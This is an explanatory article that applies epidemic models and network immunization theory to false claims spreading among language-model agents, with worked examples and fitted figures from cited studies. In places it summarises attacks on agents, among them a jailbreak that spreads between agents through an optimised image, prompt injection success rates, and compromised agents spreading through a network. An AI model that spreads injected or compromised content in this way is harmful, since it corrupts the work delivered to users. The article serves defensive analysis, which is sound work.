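# Epidemic models and network immunization for protecting language-model agents against false claims

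## What does it mean to treat a false claim as an infection among language-model agents?

Epidemic models describe mathematically how a disease spreads through a population, and network immunization is the study of whom to vaccinate when there is not enough vaccine for everyone. Researchers have applied both to rumours, computer viruses and, in the last few years, groups of AI agents that read one another's messages. In such a group, the infection may be just a mistake, such as a wrong version number or an invented citation.

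A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads text, called its context, and writes text in reply. The surrounding program may then run code, search the web or send the reply to another agent. Developers link several agents partly to divide the work and partly because they expect the agents to catch one another's errors. An agent network is a set of agents with a directed link from each agent to every agent that reads its output.

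### How a false claim travels

Suppose a software team has one supervisor agent and nine workers. The workers report only to the supervisor, which passes on whatever the team needs to know. One worker reports that the project requires version 2 of pandas, a data analysis library, when it actually requires an older version. The program copies this report into the supervisor's context. The supervisor then states in its next instructions that the project uses pandas 2, and the program copies that sentence into all nine workers' contexts. All nine now write code for the wrong version, though most may never mention the version and just call functions that the older one lacks.

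The worker's report is the seed, the first appearance of the false claim in the network. No attacker was involved here, but the claim could also have entered through a retrieved document or a malicious message.

An agent is exposed to a claim when the claim enters its context, whether or not the agent accepts it. The agent adopts the claim when it asserts it or relies on it in its own output, and transmits the claim when other agents read that output and are exposed in turn. Defences can act on different stages of this process. Removing a link between agents prevents exposures, while making an agent more sceptical means it adopts fewer claims from the same messages.

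Adoption is the hardest of these to define. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output logically entails the claim, or if removing or negating the claim in the context would invalidate the output's conclusion or action. Repeating the claim is neither necessary nor sufficient for adoption. A text search for "pandas 2" would therefore wrongly flag a worker that writes "the supervisor specifies pandas 2, but the project's own files require an older version", since that worker repeats the claim but rejects it. The search would also miss a worker that adopts the claim by calling a function found only in pandas 2 without mentioning the version.

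The definition concerns what an agent writes, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether a language model believes anything. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, also determine each agent's state from the message record. An agent is exposed if it has received the claim but has not asserted it or passed it on, infectious if it uses or passes on the claim as true, and corrected if it explicitly rejects the claim while the evidence for the correction is still available.

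Experimenters still need a way to measure adoption. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests in which some agents' prompts contain a false passage. On questions with free-form answers, an agent counts as an adopter only if it gives the particular wrong answer that the passage implies. Counting every wrong answer would include errors that the models would have made without the passage. Xie and colleagues used a cruder measure when they first calibrated their model. They planted a random codeword and marked an agent as infected if the exact string appeared in its output. This is a clean test of copying, but an agent has no reason to rely on a meaningless string or doubt it, so the resulting rates may not apply to a plausible error.

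False claims can also spread without direct messages. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulates social networks in which fabricators plant false claims in messages and in articles on a simulated web. Honest agents may accept a claim, store it in memory and republish it in articles that other agents then use as evidence. This loop can keep a false belief going after the fabricators have withdrawn, but a map of only which agents message each other would not show the spread through articles.

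### The SI, SIS and SIR models

The simplest epidemic models sort a population into a few states and set rules for moving between them. Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2014), in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, review the standard ones. Their states translate to agents as follows:

- **Susceptible (S):** the agent is not currently asserting the claim or relying on it, but could come to do so.
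- **Infected (I):** the agent has adopted the claim, and its output exposes its readers.
- **Recovered (R):** the agent has dropped the claim and will not adopt it again.

The adoption probability, β, is the chance per round that one exposure to a peer that has adopted the claim leads an agent to adopt it. The recovery probability, δ, is the chance per round that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it. If δ is 0.25, an adoption lasts four rounds on average.

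Suppose every agent reads *k* others, picked at random, and a share *i* of all agents assert the claim. Each agent then reads about *ki* peers that assert it per round, and while that number is small, the agent's chance of adopting the claim is roughly β*ki*. Multiplying this chance by the share of agents still susceptible gives the share of all agents that newly adopt the claim each round.

In the SI model, agents adopt the claim and never let go of it. The change in *i* over one round is

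Δ*i* = β*ki*(1 − *i*)

and *i* climbs until everyone has adopted. This is a fair description of the early phase of any outbreak, when few agents have had time to recover. It may also suit a team whose shared record keeps every statement and whose members check none of them.

The SIS model adds recovery without immunity. An agent that drops the claim goes back to being susceptible, and the next message can mislead it again:

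Δ*i* = β*ki*(1 − *i*) − δ*i*

Here the claim can settle at a steady level, with some agents dropping it as others take it up.

In the SIR model, recovery is permanent. Writing *s* for the share of agents that have never adopted the claim,

Δ*i* = β*kis* − δ*i*

Since *s* can only fall, the outbreak always ends, although it may reach most of the network first.

The analogy between an agent and a patient is weakest in the recovered state. A person who recovers from measles stays immune, but an agent's resistance to a particular claim may consist of a few lines of correction in its context, and the agent loses that resistance when those lines are removed. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which applies epidemic states to misbehaving agents, therefore assigns each state to a context rather than to a model. The same underlying model can be infected in one session and clean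 in another at the same time, and resetting a session can return it from recovered to susceptible.

Xie and colleagues use SIS-type equations, but follow each agent separately instead of the overall share. They also assume that every adopting peer makes one independent attempt per round. If β were 0.5, an agent with two adopting peers would escape both with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Independence is a strong assumption because the agent sees both messages together and can compare them.

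The simulations in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) use epidemic models without testing them. SI and SIR rules determine which agents an extremist narrative reaches and how strongly, with an infection probability of 0.45 and a recovery probability of 0.1 for SIR. Because the experiment takes these rules as an input, the shape of the resulting epidemic is not evidence that language models pass claims along in this way.

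### Reproduction number, degree and spectral radius

The reproduction number, R (not the recovered state), is the factor by which adoptions multiply each generation while few agents have adopted the claim. If R is 2, one adoption leads to two, then four, then eight. If R is 0.5, eight adoptions lead to four, then two, then one, and the claim dies out.

In the simplest case, R is the number of agents that one adopter exposes, multiplied by the chance that each of them adopts. Niu and colleagues checked this arithmetic with six copies of the model grok-4.3 and 36 invented two-choice problems. They planted a false answer in one agent and varied how many neighbours it had. On average, 0.667 neighbours adopted the answer when there were two, 1.333 when there were four, and 1.667 when there were five, which is always one third. That fraction resulted from the design. Every agent saw a reliability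 score for its own source, the false report had a score of 0.80, and two of the six private sources scored lower than that. The model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore confirms that more links mean more adoptions when each link carries the same risk, but it did not test how readily agents believe an ordinary message without a score.

It also shows how soon a claim can stop spreading in a small network. With five neighbours, adoptions multiplied by 1.667 in the first generation. In the 12 problems that the researchers followed to the end, adoptions then stopped because the seed had already exposed every other agent. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues caution that even with R above 1, an outbreak can die out by chance while it is still small, and that the standard equations are reliable only for large populations. Most agent teams are too small to meet that condition.

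R can still be measured among agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied malicious text that spreads between agents and found that agents infected early in a run each passed it to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the language model. Agents varied widely around these averages, and a few did most of the spreading.

One reason for such unevenness is that agents differ in degree, the number of links they have. An agent's out-degree is the number of agents that read it, and its in-degree is the number of agents it reads. If a planner writes to a coder and the coder writes to a reviewer, the coder has an in-degree of 1 and an out-degree of 1. The reviewer has an out-degree of 0 because no agent reads it. A hub is an agent with far more links than most others. The supervisor of the software team is a hub because it reads every worker and every worker reads it, so it can receive a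 false claim from any worker and pass it to all the others.

The spectral radius, ρ, describes how strongly the whole network can amplify a signal, whereas degree describes a single agent. ρ is the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix that has a 1 wherever the agent in the row reads the agent in the column and a 0 elsewhere. Equivalently, if every agent starts with a positive value, and at each step every agent's value becomes the sum of the values of the agents it reads, ρ is the long-run growth factor per step.

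Two agents that read each other swap values, so ρ is 1. Among three agents that all read one another, each adds up the other two agents' values, and ρ is 2. Now consider a supervisor linked both ways to four workers. If the supervisor starts at 2 and each worker at 1, one step later the supervisor has 4 and each worker has 2. Every value has doubled, so the supervisor's four links bring ρ to 2 even though each worker has only one link.

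The spectral radius, ρ, measures whether a network can keep recirculating and multiplying a claim, not how far the claim travels on a single pass. A one-way chain has a ρ of 0 because no agent passes output back to an earlier one, but a false claim can still travel the length of the chain. When Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice at the head of a four-agent chain built with LangChain, an average of 89.2% of the agents adopted it.

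### From rumours to computer viruses to agents

People compared the spread of ideas to the spread of disease long before language models existed. Rapoport and his co-workers published rumour models from 1948 onwards, according to *Epidemic Modelling* (1999). In *Epidemics and Rumours*, Daley and Kendall (1964) then used mathematical epidemiology to study how a rumour spreads, crediting Goffman and Newill with drawing attention to the analogy. Their note already gives the main warning about the analogy, which is that the mathematics carries over but even the qualitative results need not match what the comparison with epidemics suggests, because they depend on how people take up a rumour and how they stop telling it.

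Researchers next applied epidemic models to computer viruses. Xu, Lu and Xu (2012), in *Push- and Pull-based Epidemic Spreading in Networks*, trace that field to Kephart and White, who in 1991 began adapting biological models that treat all members of a population alike. Their follow-up, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), compared theory with incidents on real machines. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in an incident, partly because many spread too weakly to sustain an epidemic. Those that did spread were slower than exponential growth would imply. Kephart and White attributed this to people exchanging software locally, which meant that spread depended on who was in contact with whom as well as on the virus.

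Gu and colleagues' *Agent Smith* extended the idea of infection to language-model agents in 2024. It showed a jailbreak, an input that defeats a model's safety training, spreading among agents that met in random pairs. By 2026, Xie and colleagues and Niu and colleagues were using epidemic equations to model the spread of ordinary factual errors.

### A ten-agent example

The running example is the software team, in which one supervisor is linked both ways to nine workers and the workers are not linked to each other. The team follows the SIS model, with β = 0.3 and δ = 0.5. In each round, a supervisor that has adopted the false claim has a 30% chance of convincing each worker that has not, and a worker that has adopted it has the same chance of convincing the supervisor. Any agent that has adopted the claim has a 50% chance of dropping it each round.

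These values are illustrative. When Xie and colleagues fitted their model to records of attacks on six agent frameworks, β ranged from 0.22 to 0.985, and δ never exceeded 0.02. A recovery probability of 0.5 therefore describes a team that corrects itself far more often than those frameworks did.

Suppose the team's developer can harden only some of the ten agents. Hardening, the counterpart of vaccination, means any change that makes an agent less likely to adopt or pass on false claims. Epidemic theorists have studied the equivalent question of whom to vaccinate for decades, and they have definite answers. Whether the developer should act on those answers depends on how well the comparison with disease holds for agents that can weigh one peer's message against another's, reword a claim before passing it on, and be misled again after accepting a correction.

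## When does a false claim spread, and how many agents must resist it?

Before choosing which agents to harden, the software team's developer needs to know whether a false claim would spread without any hardening, and how much hardening would stop it. Both answers depend on the reproduction number, R. The easiest way to calculate R is to assume at first that agents read one another at random, and then replace that assumption with the real links between them.

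### Random mixing

If *k* agents read each message, and each reader adopts the claim and passes it on with probability *p*, then R = *kp*. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) uses this formula to work out when one compromised trading agent could set off an outbreak. Its stand-in for *p* is the published success rate of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The most resistant model in the benchmark it used was Claude Opus 4.6, against which 10.7% of attacks succeeded. At that rate, R is 0.96 with nine readers per message and 1.07 with ten. On a forum where every agent reads every post, R would therefore exceed the threshold of 1 even for this model once the forum had eleven agents.

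An outbreak can die out by chance even when R is above 1, so Wang and Saxena treat the spread as a branching process, in which each adopter independently convinces a random number of its readers. If each reader has a 10.7% chance of being convinced, the chance that one seed starts an outbreak that never dies out is 14% with ten readers per adopter and 85% with twenty. At 29.6%, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chance with ten readers is 97%. These figures are upper estimates, since an agent that obeys an injected instruction won't always pass it on. They also describe attacks, and an agent may accept an ordinary mistake from a colleague more readily than it obeys a stranger's instruction.

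Now suppose the developer fully hardens a share *h* of the agents, chosen at random, so that they never adopt the claim. Only a share 1 − *h* of each adopter's readers can still adopt it, and R falls to R(1 − *h*). This is below 1 when

*h* > 1 − 1/R

The right-hand side is the herd immunity threshold. If R is 2, half the agents must resist the claim, and if R is 5, four fifths must. Measles has an R of roughly 12 to 18, so stopping it requires immunity in more than nine people out of ten. For the Claude Opus 4.6 figure, the threshold is 7% with ten readers per message and 53% with twenty. If hardening works only some of the time, more agents must be hardened to reach the threshold.

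Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, analysed another form of random mixing. In each round of their simulation, a program splits the agents into random pairs, and one agent in each pair asks a question while the other answers. An infected questioner infects its partner with probability β, but an infected answerer can't infect the questioner. Every infected agent recovers with probability δ per round. If a share *c* of the agents is infected, a pair produces a new infection with probability β*c*(1 − *c*). There is one pair for every two agents, so the change in *c* over one round is

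Δ*c* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − δ*c*

While *c* is small, the infection grows if β is greater than 2δ, so R is β/2δ. Above this threshold, the infected share settles at 1 − 2δ/β, or 1 − 1/R. This is also the herd immunity threshold, because in both cases the infection stops growing when only 1/R of the agents are left to infect. At that point each infected agent infects exactly one other, whether the rest are immune or already infected.

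The condition for spread doesn't depend on the size of the population, which also has little effect on speed. The number of rounds needed to infect a given share of *N* agents grows with the logarithm of *N*. If every exposure succeeds and no agent recovers, going from a million agents to a billion adds only about 14 rounds. In a simulation with one million agents built on the model LLaVA-1.5, Gu and colleagues infected almost all of them in 27 to 31 rounds.

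They achieved this with an image optimised so that agents would retrieve it from memory and send it on, which kept β close to 1. An infected agent recovered only when newer images pushed this one out of its album. An ordinary false claim has neither advantage, so we can't use the 27-round figure to estimate how fast one would spread. The logarithmic relationship still applies, though. Once R is above 1, spreading time grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, so a network's size gives it little protection.

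R also measures spread per generation of infections rather than per hour. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the median time between an agent's infection and the infections it caused was ten time steps for every model tested, mainly because of how often the schedule gave agents a turn.

### Putting the links back

The developer's team doesn't mix at random, since the workers only ever hear from the supervisor. Xie and colleagues derive a condition for a network with any pattern of links. Write *x*ᵢ(*t*) for the probability that agent *i* asserts the claim, or relies on it, in round *t*. Their update rule is

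*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*x*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *x*ᵢ(*t*)) [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*x*ⱼ(*t*))]

where the product runs over the agents *j* that agent *i* reads. The first term is the chance that the agent had already adopted the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it had not, multiplied by the chance that at least one peer convinces it. The product is the chance that every peer fails, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds.

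The condition for early growth follows in four steps:

1. At the start of an outbreak every *x* is small, so 1 − *x*ᵢ is close to 1 and can be dropped.
2. For small *x*, the bracket is close to β times the sum of the peers' *x* values. If β is 0.3 and an agent reads two peers that each have a 10% chance of asserting the claim, the exact value is 0.0591 and the approximation is 0.06.
3. The rule is now *x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) ≈ (1 − δ)*x*ᵢ(*t*) + βΣⱼ*x*ⱼ(*t*). Each agent keeps a fraction 1 − δ of its own value and adds β times the values of the agents it reads.
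4. In the long run, the summing multiplies the values by the spectral radius, ρ, per step. The whole rule therefore multiplies adoption by 1 − δ + βρ per round.

This factor is greater than 1 exactly when

βρ > δ

Dividing by δ gives R = βρ/δ. An adoption lasts 1/δ rounds on average, and while few agents have adopted the claim, each adoption produces about βρ new ones per round.

The approximation never underestimates the chance of adoption. If both peers in the example above were certain to assert the claim, the full rule would give a chance of 0.51, and the approximation would give 0.6. A claim that dies out under the approximation therefore also dies out under the full rule.

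For the software team, ρ is 3. If the supervisor starts with a value of 3 and each of the nine workers with a value of 1, then after one step the supervisor has 9 and each worker has 3, so every value has tripled. With β = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, βρ is 0.9, well above δ. Adoption grows by a factor of 1.4 per round at first, and R is 1.8.

If the developer instead let all ten agents read one another, each would read nine peers, so ρ would be 9 and R would be 5.4, even though the agents would be no more gullible than before. Hardening eight of them would be enough to bring R below 1. If *m* agents remain unhardened, each reads *m* − 1 others that can mislead it, so R is 0.6(*m* − 1), which is 1.2 for three unhardened agents and 0.6 for two. The threshold formula gives 1 − 1/5.4, or 81.5%, which would mean hardening nine agents. This is slightly too high because the formula counts each agent as one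 of its own possible readers, an error that matters in a team of ten but hardly at all among thousands.

The formula is unsuitable for the original team. It gives 44%, but the share of agents that must resist the claim depends on which ones the developer hardens, because hardening the supervisor alone cuts every path between workers.

### Agents that differ

So far every link has had the same β and every agent the same δ. Real teams mix models, prompts and roles, so these values can differ. The next-generation matrix, K, accounts for this by grouping agents into types. Each entry is the expected number of adoptions that one adopter of a given type causes among agents of the same type or another type. R is the spectral radius of K.

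The software team has two types of agent. A supervisor that has adopted the claim exposes nine workers per round, convinces each with probability 0.3, and holds the claim for two rounds on average, so its entry for workers is 9 × 0.3 × 2, or 5.4. A worker exposes only the supervisor, so its entry is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6. Neither type causes adoptions within its own type, so it takes two generations to get from one supervisor adoption to the next. Adoptions multiply by 5.4 × 0.6, or 3.24, over those two generations, so the factor per generation is the square root of 3.24, which is 1.8, as before.

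The figure of 5.4 overestimates how many workers the supervisor convinces directly, because it counts attempts to convince workers the supervisor has already convinced. The expected number of different workers is about 4.2. In a small team, K is a better guide to how readily the claim spreads at first than to how many agents eventually adopt it.

A claim can also spread by passing back and forth between two types of agent, even if it would die out within each type alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example involving hidden compromises. Let *a* and *d* be the numbers of new cases that a compromised agent of each type causes in its own type, both below 1, and let *b* and *c* be the numbers it causes in the other type. R is above 1 when *bc* is greater than (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*). In the example, *bc* is 0.220 and the right-hand side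 is 0.1375, so the compromise spreads. After the operators isolate messages, quarantine imported material and remove compromised agents faster, *bc* falls to 0.008, the right-hand side rises to 0.572, and R drops to 0.38. Stopping the spread does not require any of the four numbers to reach zero. The values are illustrative rather than measured, but they show why testing each type of agent separately can miss an outbreak.

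Niu and colleagues write each entry of K as the product of four factors: the chance that the receiving agent has no correction of the claim available, the chance that it adopts the claim instead of rejecting it, the rate at which the sender exposes it to the claim, and the average time the sender keeps asserting the claim. Halving any one of these across the whole network therefore halves R. This means that having agents check facts in advance can reduce R as much as making them harder to convince, although the benefit depends on how long they retain what they found.

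### Do more links always mean more spread?

R tripled from the star to the complete network because every new link added exposure. Niu and colleagues show that this result depends on an assumption about how agents communicate.

Let *q* be the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim. In the first case, each link carries a fixed total exposure, τ, while an agent asserts the claim, so R is *q*τρ. If every agent has *k* links in each direction, R is *q*τ*k*, and doubling the number of links doubles R.

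In the second case, each sender divides a fixed total exposure, *b*, equally among its readers, so an agent with ten readers gives each a tenth of *b*. A sender causes *qb* adoptions however many readers it has, so R is *qb* for any network in which every agent has at least one reader. In the star, for example, the supervisor causes *qb* adoptions among the workers and a worker causes *qb* in the supervisor, so R, the square root of the product, is *qb*.

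Which case applies depends on how the developer builds the system. If the program copies each message in full into every reader's context, a new reader adds no work for the sender, and the first case fits better. Wang and Saxena's forum is an extreme example. If an agent can hold only one conversation at a time, extra contacts only divide its conversations among more partners. This is also why the *Agent Smith* condition doesn't depend on the number of agents, since each agent there had one partner per round however many others it might have met. A developer who wants to reduce spread by removing links should first check that the remaining links won't carry more messages as a result. Removing links also leaves agents with fewer independent answers to compare.

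Niu and colleagues tested the two cases in 21,000 simulated runs with 32 agents, each linked to between 8 and 30 others. They counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents adopted the claim. With fixed exposure per link and *q* = 1/3, increasing each agent's links from 16 to 30 raised R from 0.64 to 1.20 and the share of runs with an outbreak from 4.6% to 19.6%. With *q* = 2/3, the same change raised the share from 26.6% to 58.4%.

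With a fixed budget per sender, R stayed the same at every density, as the theory requires, but at an R of 1.2 the share of outbreaks still ranged from 15.8% to 28.2% across the densities tested. R describes how adoptions multiply when almost every agent is still susceptible, which soon stops being true in a group of 32.

The simulations also show that the threshold is not sharp in a group of this size. Nearly one run in twenty became an outbreak when R was 0.64, and only one in five did when R was 1.20. A developer who lowers R from just above 1 to just below it should expect only a modest improvement.

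The same researchers ran an experiment with six copies of grok-4.3, but it covers only the first case because every link carried a full report. In the 12 problems they followed until the claim stopped spreading, the claim reached an average of 1 of the other five agents when the six formed a ring, and 1.67 both when each had four neighbours and when all were linked.

That plateau follows from the displayed reliability scores and isn't evidence that extra links eventually stop mattering. Because the model always followed the scores, the claim could convince only the two agents whose private source scored below the false report. When one of those two was the seed, only the other could be convinced, so the claim could reach at most 1.67 agents on average. When each agent had four neighbours, the claim already reached every agent that could adopt it.

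### What can happen when R is below 1

The condition βρ > δ tells a developer whether adoptions will keep multiplying. A claim can do plenty of damage without that.

The one-way chain shows most clearly that a false claim can spread widely even when R is 0. The chain's spectral radius is 0, so R is 0 however gullible the agents are, and the herd immunity threshold suggests that no agent needs hardening. But if a claim is planted in the first of five agents, and each later agent reads its predecessor once and adopts the claim with probability 0.9, the claim reaches the last agent with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. When Xie and colleagues planted a codeword in a five-agent chain, an average of 92% of the agents had repeated it by the end of the run. The spread has to stop at the last agent, but in a pipeline that agent delivers the finished work.

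Where a false claim enters also matters in a network with loops. Suppose the developer improves the software team's checking until an agent drops a false claim with probability 0.95 per round. R falls to 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95. If the supervisor adopts a false claim, it exposes nine workers in the first round and convinces each with probability 0.3, so an average of 2.7 workers adopt the claim. Nearly all of them drop it a round later, and so does the supervisor. But by then the workers have reported back, and the supervisor has a better than even chance of adopting the claim again. If the claim had started with a worker, an average of only 0.3 agents would have adopted it in the first round. R is the same in both cases because it describes the network's long-run behaviour, which does not depend on where the claim entered.

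Even under random mixing, an R below 1 only limits the damage from each seed. One seed leads to R further adoptions, then R², then R³, and so on. Including the seed, the total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

Each new error leads on average to two adoptions, including the first, at R = 0.5, five at 0.8, and twenty at 0.95, if the network is large enough. A system that produces ten new errors a day with R at 0.8 will therefore have about fifty adoptions a day, even though none of the errors becomes an epidemic. Reducing the number of new errors reduces total adoptions in direct proportion. Reducing R helps most when R is close to 1, since going from 0.95 to 0.9 halves the total.

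A defence can bring R below 1 without causing a dramatic drop in false claims. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), six agents discussed 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, with and without a system that checks claims, adjusts how much agents trust one another and isolates unreliable ones. With the system, the estimated reproduction number for unsupported claims fell from 1.08 to 0.81, and the hallucination rate fell by 39%, from 11.8% to 7.2%. In networks with a few highly connected agents, R fell from 1.21 to 0.92. Jamshidi describes this as a shift from self-sustaining spread to controlled decline. The drop in the hallucination rate is the more useful result, because five rounds give claims little time to become an epidemic at an R of 1.08, and the agents kept making mistakes of their own after R fell.

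### Fitted values, and what happens when agents rarely recover

To calculate R for a real system, a developer needs values for β and δ. Xie and colleagues estimated them for four kinds of network, running each kind 20 times with five agents and five rounds. The claim was their random codeword. The last column of the table shows βρ/δ, calculated from their estimates.

| Network of five agents | β | δ | Share of agents reached | R = βρ/δ |
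|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, linked both ways | 0.670 | 0.000 | 100% | infinite |
| One-way chain | 0.920 | 0.005 | 92.0% | 0 |
| Chain with some links back | 0.850 | 0.020 | 82.3% | 0 to 74, depending on the links |
| Every agent reads every other | 0.370 | 0.025 | 98.2% | 59 |

The values of R are almost useless for predicting how widely the codeword spread. They range from zero to infinity, yet between 82% and 100% of the agents repeated the codeword in every network, and it spread more widely in the chain with an R of 0 than in the chain with links back.

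For the chain, the cause is the missing loop. For the others, it is division by a number close to zero. In the last row, δ is 0.025 and R is 59. If δ were 0.005, R would be 296, but an observer watching five rounds could hardly tell the difference, because at either value most adopters would still be repeating the codeword when the run ended. Xie and colleagues call R ill-conditioned when δ is near zero, meaning that tiny errors in δ produce large errors in R, and recommend checking whether βρ is greater than δ instead.

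The herd immunity threshold has the same problem. The full formula is 1 − δ/βρ, which approaches 100% as δ approaches zero. If agents never drop a claim, even two unhardened agents that read each other are enough for a claim to spread, because one will eventually convince the other. In the fully linked team of ten, the developer would have to harden nine agents instead of eight. Hardening nine would prevent any growth, however long the team runs, but a team whose task ends after five rounds doesn't need that guarantee.

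The experiment probably also made δ look smaller than it would be for a real error, partly because the codeword was meaningless. In addition, once all five agents in a run had repeated it, the researchers recorded every later round as fully infected, so the data couldn't show any recovery after that point. Because this setup gave agents little opportunity to recover, the estimates don't establish that they never recover from false claims.

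In the β column, the value is 0.92 for the chain, where an agent reads one peer, and 0.37 for the complete network, where it reads four. It should be roughly the same in every row if, as Xie and colleagues intend, β captures how susceptible the agents are and ρ captures the effect of the network. Each message may count for less when an agent has more of them to read, which would put real agents somewhere between Niu and colleagues' two cases. Part of the difference may instead come from the fitting method, which started every agent at the same average level of adoption rather than placing the codeword in one agent. Whatever the cause, a developer who used a β measured in a pipeline to predict a group chat would probably overestimate the spread.

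The close match between the fitted curves and the data is also weak evidence, because each fit adjusts two numbers to match an average curve at four points in time. The comparison with a rival version of the model is more informative. That version adds up the peers' influence as a continuous rate instead of treating each peer as a separate attempt, and its average squared error on the chain was about twenty times larger.

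The same researchers also fitted the model to runs in which attackers planted false claims in realistic tasks. Two of the frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, arrange their agents in a star. For LangGraph, the estimated β was 0.47 and the attacks corrupted the final product in 99.7% of runs. For CrewAI, the figures were 0.22 and 42.2%. With a supervisor and three workers, ρ is about 1.73, so CrewAI's R is 19. At that value, nearly every agent should end up with the claim, given enough time, but more than half of CrewAI's runs ended with a clean product. The star arrangement and an R far above 1 were therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

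R can even rise when a defence works. In another set of LangGraph runs without any defence, β was 0.42 and δ was 0.08, which gives an R of about 9, and 80% of the agents had adopted the claim by the end. When the researchers added a strict filter that checks claims before passing messages on, β fell to 0.04 and only 4% of the agents adopted the claim. But the estimate of δ also fell, to 0.00, presumably because so few adoptions were left to recover from. Taken literally, that estimate makes R infinite.

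The difference βρ − δ is a better measure, and it fell from 0.65 without the filter to 0.07 with it. Both values are above zero, so by the strict criterion the claim can spread in either case. But in a network large enough to leave room for growth, ten steps at the first rate would multiply adoptions about 150-fold, while ten steps at the second would only double them. Xie and colleagues regard R as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk. If a team of agents works for only a few rounds, the developer will learn more from the growth per round and the number of rounds than from whether R is above 1.

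## Which agents should be hardened first?

The threshold 1 − 1/R is the fraction of agents to harden when a developer chooses them at random. In the software team, a random choice picks a worker nine times out of ten, and hardening one worker achieves very little.

With β = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the team's R is 0.6 times its spectral radius, ρ. If the developer fully hardens the supervisor, ρ falls from 3 to 0, because every path between two workers runs through the supervisor. A worker can still make a mistake, but it doesn't spread to any other agent. If the developer hardens workers instead and leaves *n* of them unhardened, ρ is √*n* and R is 0.6√*n*. R is 1.04 with three unhardened workers and 0.85 with two, so the developer must harden seven of the nine workers to bring R below 1.

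These figures assume that hardening always works. If it prevents only a share *e* of the supervisor's adoptions, R is 1.8√(1 − *e*). Halving the supervisor's adoptions leaves R at 1.27, and R drops below 1 only when *e* exceeds 0.69. Hardening all ten agents to the same strength gives an R of 1.8(1 − *e*), which drops below 1 when *e* exceeds 0.44. Either strong protection for the supervisor or weaker protection for all ten agents can bring R below 1, so the choice depends on which takes fewer resources.

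If all ten agents read one another, their positions in the network give no reason to harden one over another. The developer must harden eight and can choose them on other grounds, such as which agents are most easily misled or which produce the final work.

### Why random protection fails when a few hubs are very large

Let λ stand for β/δ. If agents mix at random and each has *k* links, R is λ*k*. When the number of links varies, the average is misleading, because a claim that follows a random link is more likely to arrive at an agent with many links. An agent with 400 links sits at the end of a hundred times as many links as an agent with 4. Writing ⟨*k*⟩ for the average number of links and ⟨*k*²⟩ for the average of its square, the agent at the end of a random link has ⟨*k*²⟩/⟨*k*⟩ links on average. R is λ times this number, and the claim spreads when

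λ > ⟨*k*⟩/⟨*k*²⟩

In a network of 10,000 agents where 9,900 have 4 links each and 100 have 400 each, the average is about 8 links, but ⟨*k*²⟩/⟨*k*⟩ is about 203. With λ = 0.1, R is about 20, whereas it would be 0.8 if every agent had 8 links. Random hardening would have to cover 95% of the agents to bring R below 1. Hardening only the 100 hubs, which are 1% of the agents, brings R down to about 0.25 because it also removes about half of the other agents' links.

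*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) showed that this effect can push the threshold for λ towards zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated the SIS model on networks of up to 8.5 million nodes. Each new node linked to three existing nodes and was more likely to link to those that already had many links. In such a network, the share of nodes with *k* links falls roughly as 1/*k*³, a pattern called scale-free because no number of links is typical. As the network grows, so do its largest hubs, and ⟨*k*²⟩ increases without limit. The threshold therefore keeps falling, and even an infection that spreads very poorly can persist if the network is large enough.

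Although the threshold approaches zero as the network grows, it stays above zero in any network that someone could build. It is about 2/(*m* ln *N*), where *N* is the number of nodes and *m* is the number of links that each new node makes. With *m* = 3, the threshold is 0.072 for ten thousand nodes and 0.048 for a million, both less than half the 0.167 it would be if every node had the same six links.

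An outbreak can stay small even when the threshold is low. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculate that the infected share settles at about 2e^(−1/*m*λ), which is a quarter of one percent for *m* = 3 and λ = 0.05. They suggest this explains why some real computer viruses survived for more than a year while infecting very few machines.

The calculation assumes that nodes keep changing partners. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) studies networks with fixed links, where the largest eigenvalue, ρ, sets the threshold. A hub with *k* two-way links has a ρ of √*k* by itself, so under SIS rules the hub and its neighbours can keep a claim circulating once *k* exceeds (δ/β)², whatever the rest of the network looks like. This doesn't happen in the SIR model, because a hub that has recovered cannot be misled again by the neighbours it misled. The SIR threshold disappears only if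 the network is scale-free. The danger from a single hub therefore depends partly on whether corrections last.

### What targeting the best-connected nodes achieves

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, followed up in 2002 by comparing ways of choosing whom to immunize. If a share *g* of nodes, picked at random, is immune, the infection dies out when

1 − *g* < ⟨*k*⟩/(λ⟨*k*²⟩)

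At λ = 0.25, the finite-size threshold above implies immunizing about 71% of the nodes in a ten-thousand-node network and 81% in a million-node network. An infinite network would require immunizing every node.

Immunizing the best-connected nodes first changes this completely. The approximate threshold becomes

*g* ≈ e^(−2/*m*λ)

which for *m* = 3 and λ = 0.25 is 7%. The simulations put it at about 16%. Both are far below 71%, but a defender who trusted the formula would have protected fewer than half the nodes required. An intermediate scheme, which immunizes a larger share of nodes in each better-connected group without covering the top group completely, has a calculated threshold of 19%.

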